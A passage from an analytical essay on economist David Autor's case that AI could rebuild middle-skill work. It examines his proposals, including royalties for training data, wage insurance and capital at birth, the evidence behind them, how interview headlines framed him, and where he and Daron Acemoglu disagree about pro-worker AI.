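He also doubts that new jobs will make up for this, even if there are enough of them. He told Hanauer that Pittsburgh recovered from the collapse of steel, but that the people doing well there now work in education and health care and are not former steelworkers. In October 2026 he told *Fortune* that AI may similarly eliminate some specialties while creating others, and that the workers who lose the old careers generally won't get the new ones.

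### What he asked for

Hanauer asked Autor what he would do about AI if he were in charge of the world. Autor said he would start with intellectual property, because it was easy. He wanted AI companies to pay people whose work they use for training. On WBUR he had compared the situation to Napster, which let people share music without paying for it before streaming companies such as Spotify set up a system of royalties.

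A royalty would be fair to someone like Cooper, but it would not protect his career, and he would still have the same problem as the taxi driver. It would pay him for the use of his recordings, but his former clients could still buy a synthetic voice, perhaps one trained on other actors who accepted the terms.

Autor also wanted public money for good uses of AI, especially in health care and education. By January 2026 he was calling for a "moonshot" in health care. He said at least half of American health spending is public, so the government has the leverage to change which tasks nurses, aides and X-ray technicians may do, and to pay for tools that help them. Changing the permitted tasks would deal with the licensing rules, which better tools alone would leave in place.

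When Hanauer's co-host asked what would stop a few AI companies from taking all the gains, Autor agreed this was a serious risk. He said workers' share would depend on competition between employers, labor standards and whether workers had a voice. This was the vaguest part of his answer, even though his hopes for wages depend on it, and he did not say which laws he would change.

Autor wanted people who lose their jobs to get help whatever the cause. The United States has programs for workers displaced by trade but not for those displaced by technology, and he saw no sense in the distinction. He often pointed out that Denmark spends ten times as much as the United States, as a share of GDP, on retraining people and getting them back to work. But he had doubts about retraining. Most adults don't want to go back to school, he said in San Francisco: "They didn't love it the first time." He hoped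 AI could make training less like a classroom lecture and more like practice in a flight simulator.

He also came to favor giving every child some capital at birth, so that people would own part of whatever replaced their labor. In January 2026 he said he thought there was a 20-year lead time for this to work. In the essay with Thompson, he was highly confident only that most adults would still work in familiar kinds of jobs in 2030, and he was less certain about 2040.

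### Does wage insurance work?

The policy he describes in most detail is wage insurance, a temporary payment that covers part of the pay cut when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. He models it on a program for workers who lost their jobs to trade, which he credits to the Obama administration. In January, he explained that if someone went from $25 an hour to $15, the government would pay half the difference, bringing them up to $20. He gave the limits as $5,000 and two years. A full-time worker in his example would reach the $5,000 limit in 25 weeks.

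The evidence comes from *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024). The program was open only to workers aged 50 or older, according to the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, so the three economists used Census records to compare people on either side of the age limit. Eligible workers went back to work about three months sooner than similar ineligible workers and earned about $18,000 more over four years, not counting the insurance payments.

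Autor told Pitchfork Economics that the program got people back to work faster but "didn't help them recover earnings per se". He was right that it didn't lead to better-paid jobs, but eligible workers did earn more in total because they spent less time unemployed. In January he said the program more than paid for itself, and Hyman and colleagues did find that lower unemployment payments and higher tax revenue covered its cost even under conservative assumptions.

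In his interviews he left out the age limit, which matters because he wants to offer wage insurance to anyone who loses a job involuntarily. A 55-year-old has few years left to benefit from a new career, so taking the next available job often makes sense. A 30-year-old translator might do better to retrain, and a subsidy for taking a worse job right away could discourage that. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of the same program in Virginia, suggests that wage insurance and the program's training may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. Retraining may therefore deserve more credit than Autor gives it.

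The savings might also shrink in a national program. Workers in the trade program could draw extended unemployment payments while they trained, so the government saved a lot when they went back to work early. Most laid-off workers have less generous benefits. Autor said in January that the idea needed more trials.

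## Did his account change with the audience, and how did it differ from Acemoglu's?

Autor made nearly the same case to every audience from 2023 to 2025. The hosts and headline writers differed more than he did, and where his answers changed, the date usually explains the change better than the audience does. His MIT colleague Daron Acemoglu agrees that AI could help people without elite credentials do better work. But Acemoglu thinks the companies building AI are taking it in a different direction, and Autor has co-written two papers with him arguing this.

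### The headlines and what he said under them

The slogan "Let's use AI to reinstate the middle class" is Autor's own, from the NPR article that Michigan Public carries. It is a proposal, and NPR presents it as one in a "What if" headline. But in a subheading, NPR goes further and calls the happier scenario more likely than the bad one. Autor had only given reasons why the bad scenarios were unlikely anytime soon, which is a slightly different claim, since AI could also leave the middle class about where it is.

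Autor had made his hopeful argument about AI to NPR eleven months before *The New York Times* presented it as a change of mind in April 2024. The *Times* headline called him a "tech skeptic", and the reporter, Steve Lohr, wrote that his new position looked like "a stunning conversion". Autor partly accepted that description, saying that the facts had changed and so had his thinking. But he had been a software developer and had helped lead a computer-education nonprofit before he became an economist. His view of the old rule-following computers hadn't changed, and his hopeful argument was about generative AI.

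Autor does not appear to have softened his message for an AI company. He told the *Financial Times* that "we have a real design choice about how we deploy AI", in the excerpts that Dawson posted, and he had already made this point in August 2023 at OpenAI, to people who could make that choice. He told them that the good outcome would not happen by itself and that there was no reason to expect private companies' incentives to match society's. He suggested that they judge a tool by whether it lets someone with less formal training do more valuable work, just as an engineer working on global warming can measure carbon dioxide. He also said he was very concerned for translators, illustrators and copywriters.

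Autor's interview on *Possible* is more likely to show an effect of the audience. One of its hosts is Reid Hoffman, the technology investor who co-founded LinkedIn, and the podcast describes itself as a show about what happens if "everything breaks humanity's way". Autor's answer, as MIT News quotes it, was that people would have more secure and fulfilling work, and better education and health care everywhere. He was describing the best possible use of AI, so the question explains most of his cheerfulness. It doesn't explain why he also told the show that AI would in no sense repeat the China shock, a claim he made more cautiously to a policy magazine six months later. He may have been more relaxed with Hoffman, or what AI could do by January 2026 may have made him more cautious.

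The *Pitchfork Economics* interview allows a cleaner comparison because the show released the same conversation twice under different headlines. The December 2024 headline was about AI rebuilding the middle class, while the February 2026 one was *AI Won't Decide the Future of Work—We Will* (2026). Someone who read only the headlines might conclude that Autor had lost faith in the technology and turned to politics.

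### A doubtful host

On WBUR, Meghna Chakrabarti introduced the thesis as something Autor's "latest research has revealed", although it came from an essay about a possibility. She then spent much of the hour doubting it. She asked why AI would do anything but make the problem worse, given that politicians had failed to protect the middle class for fifty years. Autor replied, "there's no guarantee. Absolutely." He also said he preferred the phrase "middle skill jobs" to "the middle class".

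Chakrabarti had just pointed out that class is about income and security. Autor's evidence covers who can do which tasks, and a nurse's aide who does more skilled work could still have a low wage and no savings. He can therefore defend only the narrower phrase, although the essay he had come to discuss has "Middle Class" in its title.

The essay already contained the condition, so Autor was not retreating under pressure. He talked about incentives because Chakrabarti asked about politics. He said corporations weren't malevolent, but total employment wasn't their responsibility, so policy was necessary.

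Autor's optimism about AI has always been limited to work, and even there it is conditional. His greatest worries were about other effects of AI, and they did not appear in any of the headlines. In 2023 he told NPR that the labor market was "the least scary part of this", and that he was more afraid of smart weapons, misinformation and faked recordings. In December 2024 he told Pitchfork Economics that the dangers outside the labor market were "arguably more worrisome". He used China's automated censorship and surveillance as an example both at OpenAI and on WBUR. By April 2026, when the comedian Jon Stewart interviewed him and Acemoglu together on The Weekly Show, he was calling AI "God's gift to authoritarians".

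### Power or scarcity

Nick Hanauer and his co-host, Goldy, raised a different objection from Chakrabarti's, doubting that more productive workers would earn more. Hanauer said a truck driver moves far more freight than someone with a donkey, but truckers earn little because they have no power. Goldy added that truckers had earned a middle-class wage until the government deregulated trucking. Hanauer made much the same point about administrative assistants, who he said get perhaps ten times as much done with a computer as with a typewriter but earn less than they used to.

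Autor answered that truckers' wages had lagged partly because so many people can drive a truck. He also rejected Hanauer's claim that only the top 1 or 2 percent had gained from growth, saying that real incomes had also risen for the roughly 40 percent of Americans with college degrees. He said workers still receive about $6 of every $10 in the American economy, compared with about $5 worldwide and $4.50 in parts of North Africa, and that labor's share is larger in countries with more machines.

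This is surprising, and a good reply to anyone who thinks machines must enrich only their owners. But it is little help in judging how truckers will fare, because labor income also includes surgeons' salaries.

Trucking doesn't clearly support either side. Before deregulation, federal rules restricted which companies could haul freight and on which routes, and a strong union bargained with those companies. Deregulation reduced drivers' bargaining power and increased their competition at the same time. Autor's favorite example has the same problem, because nurse practitioners had to overcome doctors' opposition before they could use their expertise. Expertise can be scarce because it is hard to learn or because people with influence have kept others out, and Autor doesn't separate these two causes in his explanation of pay.

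When Autor said that nobody thinks people with doctorates are underpaid, Goldy replied that a lot of adjunct professors, who teach university courses on short contracts, would disagree. "You're absolutely right," Autor said, and attributed their low pay to competition and market structure. He could have defended himself better with his own theory, in which expertise pays badly when it isn't scarce. Universities award many more doctorates than they have permanent jobs for, so adjuncts' expertise is real but not scarce.

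After Autor left, Hanauer said the future Autor described was possible but "not probable". He compared a derivatives trader making $100 million a year with a high school calculus teacher, and doubted that the trader was more expert. Autor had already conceded that how much countries pay for the same work is "a choice of power". He and Hanauer disagree mainly about whether spreading expertise would raise wages much if workers' bargaining power stayed the same.

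### What had changed by 2026

Autor sounded more worried on Stewart's show than he had two years earlier. He had usually talked about decades of adjustment, but now he expected "a rough ride" even if things went well, because the change would come so quickly.

Autor contrasted truck drivers with call center workers, and said the United States has about 3.5 million of each. He said self-driving trucks would take decades to arrive because nobody would discard the existing trucks, but software can take over phone calls quickly. The remaining call center workers would handle the problems the AI couldn't solve and would earn more, but there would be fewer of them.

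His forecast for programming matters more to his thesis. In 2024, coding with a two-year degree was one of his main examples of the new middle-skill work. In 2026 he expected a small number of highly paid specialists and "infinity vibe coders", people who describe the program they want and let AI write it. He compared the vibe coders to Uber drivers and said they wouldn't be highly paid. Later in the same interview he again listed programming among the fields that AI could open to people without elite credentials. Both can be true only if getting into the field no longer means earning a middle-class wage. Stewart, a worried host, may have drawn out Autor's concern. Still, AI had become much better at writing software since 2024, which is reason enough to revise the example.

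### Acemoglu's case

Acemoglu told Lohr in 2024 that the thesis was one possible path but not necessarily the most likely. "We've been here before with other digital technologies, and it hasn't happened," he said.

Autor thinks AI differs from those technologies because it can support judgment. Whether that answers Acemoglu depends on why computers hurt middle-skill workers. If it was because computers could only follow rules, a machine that can do more might have a different effect. If it was because employers wanted to replace people, they could use AI for the same purpose. There is evidence for both explanations. Middle-skill jobs shrank across rich countries with very different unions and wage laws, which points to the technology. But some of those countries pay waiters and cleaners much better than others do, which points to institutions.

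Acemoglu also has a theory of why companies automate more than is good for the economy. He sets it out in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), written with Autor and Simon Johnson, another MIT economist, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize with Acemoglu. The theory starts from workers who earn more than they could elsewhere, a difference economists call a rent.

Suppose a worker earns $40 an hour, her next best job would pay $25, and a machine can do her work for $35. Her employer saves $5 an hour by replacing her, but the economy is $10 worse off because it has spent $35 on machinery to free up labor worth $25. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo have found evidence that companies aim automation at jobs that pay well above what the workers could earn elsewhere. Managers fighting a union have another reason to automate, because it makes them less dependent on the union's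 members. Acemoglu also told Stewart that the United States taxes labor heavily while subsidizing capital, which makes the machine look cheaper than it is.

He thinks the beliefs of AI developers matter too. He says they measure themselves by how close they are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can do everything better than the best human experts. Someone with that goal has no particular interest in a tool that makes an electrician more useful. According to The Hamilton Project, he said at a February 2026 event that government alone could not redirect AI and that researchers in the industry would have to change their priorities. He wants the public to have a say through democratic politics, and he told Stewart that the heads of a few companies should not make such choices for everyone.

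In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu also expected AI to have only a small economic effect. He estimated that within ten years companies would find it profitable to give AI just under 5 percent of work, and that this would cut its cost by about 14 percent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 percent over the whole decade. His figures came from early experiments with much weaker tools, so the estimate is now mainly of historical interest.

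By April 2026 he had become much less definite. He spoke of "tremendous advances" in the previous eight months, but said the models still couldn't do many white-collar jobs in full. His best guess was that the capabilities would come, but too slowly for investors to get their money back. He could not rule out that the whole thing was a bubble, or that it would all happen within five years.

### What they have written together

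In September 2023, five months before *Noema* published Autor's essay, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson wrote in *Can we Have Pro-Worker AI?* that the private sector was pursuing a path for generative AI that emphasized automation and the displacement of labor. They also warned that companies were using AI to monitor workers and weaken their voice, according to MIT Sloan's *AI needs to be more ‘pro-worker.’ These 5 policies can help*. Autor therefore already held a bleak view of the industry's direction when he wrote the hopeful essay, which is evidence against a change of mind. He seems to have held both views throughout and written about them separately.

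The 2026 paper is a bigger problem for him. Acemoglu and his co-authors define pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They illustrate it with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics, whose median pay was $79,000 in 2024. The first guides the job so closely that "any kid with a screwdriver" could do it, and mechanics' pay falls. The second lets trained mechanics diagnose harder faults, which helps beginners but gives veterans more competition. The third trains mechanics to service spacecraft, a field with so few workers that almost nobody loses.

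They conclude that only technology that creates new tasks, like the spacecraft tool, is unambiguously pro-worker. They call technology that lets less expert people do what experts do now "expertise-leveling", and describe its effect as ambiguous. Autor hoped for this kind of technology in 2024, when he imagined nurses doing more of a doctor's work. He was open about the competition doctors would face, and he welcomed it. But his central example is no longer clearly pro-worker under a definition he helped write.

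New tasks have not done much for the people Autor cares about most. He told Stewart that most of the new work of the last 40 years has gone to people with a lot of education. His usual example is data science, which employed 246,000 Americans in 2024 at a median of $113,000. Technology that creates new tasks is surely good for workers, but it has mostly helped graduates. The technology that might help everyone else takes something from the people already doing the job. On Stewart's show, two months after the paper came out, Autor went back to his 2024 account, describing pro-worker AI "in particular" as AI that lets people without elite credentials do more medicine, programming, law and skilled repair.

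The economist Joshua Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, complained that after reading the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues he wasn't sure anyone knew what "pro-worker AI" meant. His complaint is fair. Acemoglu and colleagues praise an assistant that coaches cleaners through their tasks and checks the results, and criticize the app Amazon uses to direct and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the two tools use similar technology but differ in intention, and they admit that an employer could turn the first into the second. That would make it hard for a government agency to decide which tools to subsidize.

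Autor and Acemoglu agree on most of the remedies. Acemoglu told Stewart he was "fully behind" wage insurance, which Autor described much as he had in January, except that the limit was now $8,000 instead of $5,000. Acemoglu wants to end the tax advantage of capital over labor.

Autor and Acemoglu both want people to own the data that AI companies train on. Autor compared the companies to the landlords who fenced off Europe's common land, an analogy he credited to the Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy. Acemoglu added a practical argument that a tool that helps a novice electrician with the hardest jobs needs records of how the best electricians handled them, and that nobody will produce good records unless they can sell them. This argument is stronger than fairness alone, but the same records could also train a system that replaces the electrician.

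Autor also returned to universal basic capital, the idea of giving every child capital at birth, and said the shares should carry voting rights. Acemoglu called it a nice addition to a working labor market. He was more worried about paying people not to work, which he thought would divide society between a few celebrated creators and everyone living off them. Autor had made a similar point to Hanauer in 2024, saying that a country where everyone seems to be a ward of the state isn't politically stable.

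### Where they still disagree

Acemoglu told Stewart that he and Autor had "one place of disagreement." He said that he thought pro-worker AI required a complete change in the industry's focus, whereas Autor thought that "whatever the companies do, somehow better things might come out." Autor interrupted to say, "I'm not sure I agree with that." By the end of the show, Autor had said that AI left to itself would not be pro-worker, which is close to Acemoglu's view.

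Autor and Acemoglu agree about what is possible and differ only a little on what causes low pay. In the 2026 paper, they say that pay depends significantly on scarce expertise, using the crossing guard as their example, and that minimum wages, unions and social norms also matter. Acemoglu puts more weight on politics. He told Stewart that from the 1940s to the mid-1970s wages grew faster for workers without degrees than for managers, and that the country "just chose a different path since 1980". Autor usually begins his account of the same years with the computer. Still, Acemoglu is much closer to Autor on this than Hanauer is.

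Autor and Acemoglu do disagree about how far AI's effects will follow its developers' intentions. As an example, Autor said that manufacturers expected computer-controlled machine tools to replace skilled machinists, but the tools turned them into programmers instead. He also thinks AI companies could earn back their investments by making hospitals and schools more productive, without putting people out of work. These are fair points, but the machine tool is a single case, and Autor's own research includes many in which employers who wanted to replace clerks succeeded.

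They disagree more sharply about AGI, although neither expects it soon. Economists usually argue that people will have work even if machines are better at everything, because it makes economic sense to use machines where their advantage is greatest and leave the rest to people. Acemoglu said this reasoning would fail if AI could do all the work very cheaply. Strictly speaking, people might still find work, but they could not charge more than the machine costs, which might not be enough to live on. Autor replied that many problems aren't computational. He said that if an AGI gave him a better plan for reorganizing MIT, MIT would not reorganize the next day. Acemoglu answered that it would if the people with the AGI also had dictatorial powers.

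They also disagree about whether the people who run AI companies are interested in helping workers. Autor said Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would be very interested if someone showed him how to make pro-worker AI. "No, they're not interested, Jon," Acemoglu said. If Autor is right, a few successful tools for nurses or electricians could change what the companies build, whereas Acemoglu's view implies that the companies will ignore those tools until taxes, laws or their own researchers give them a reason not to.
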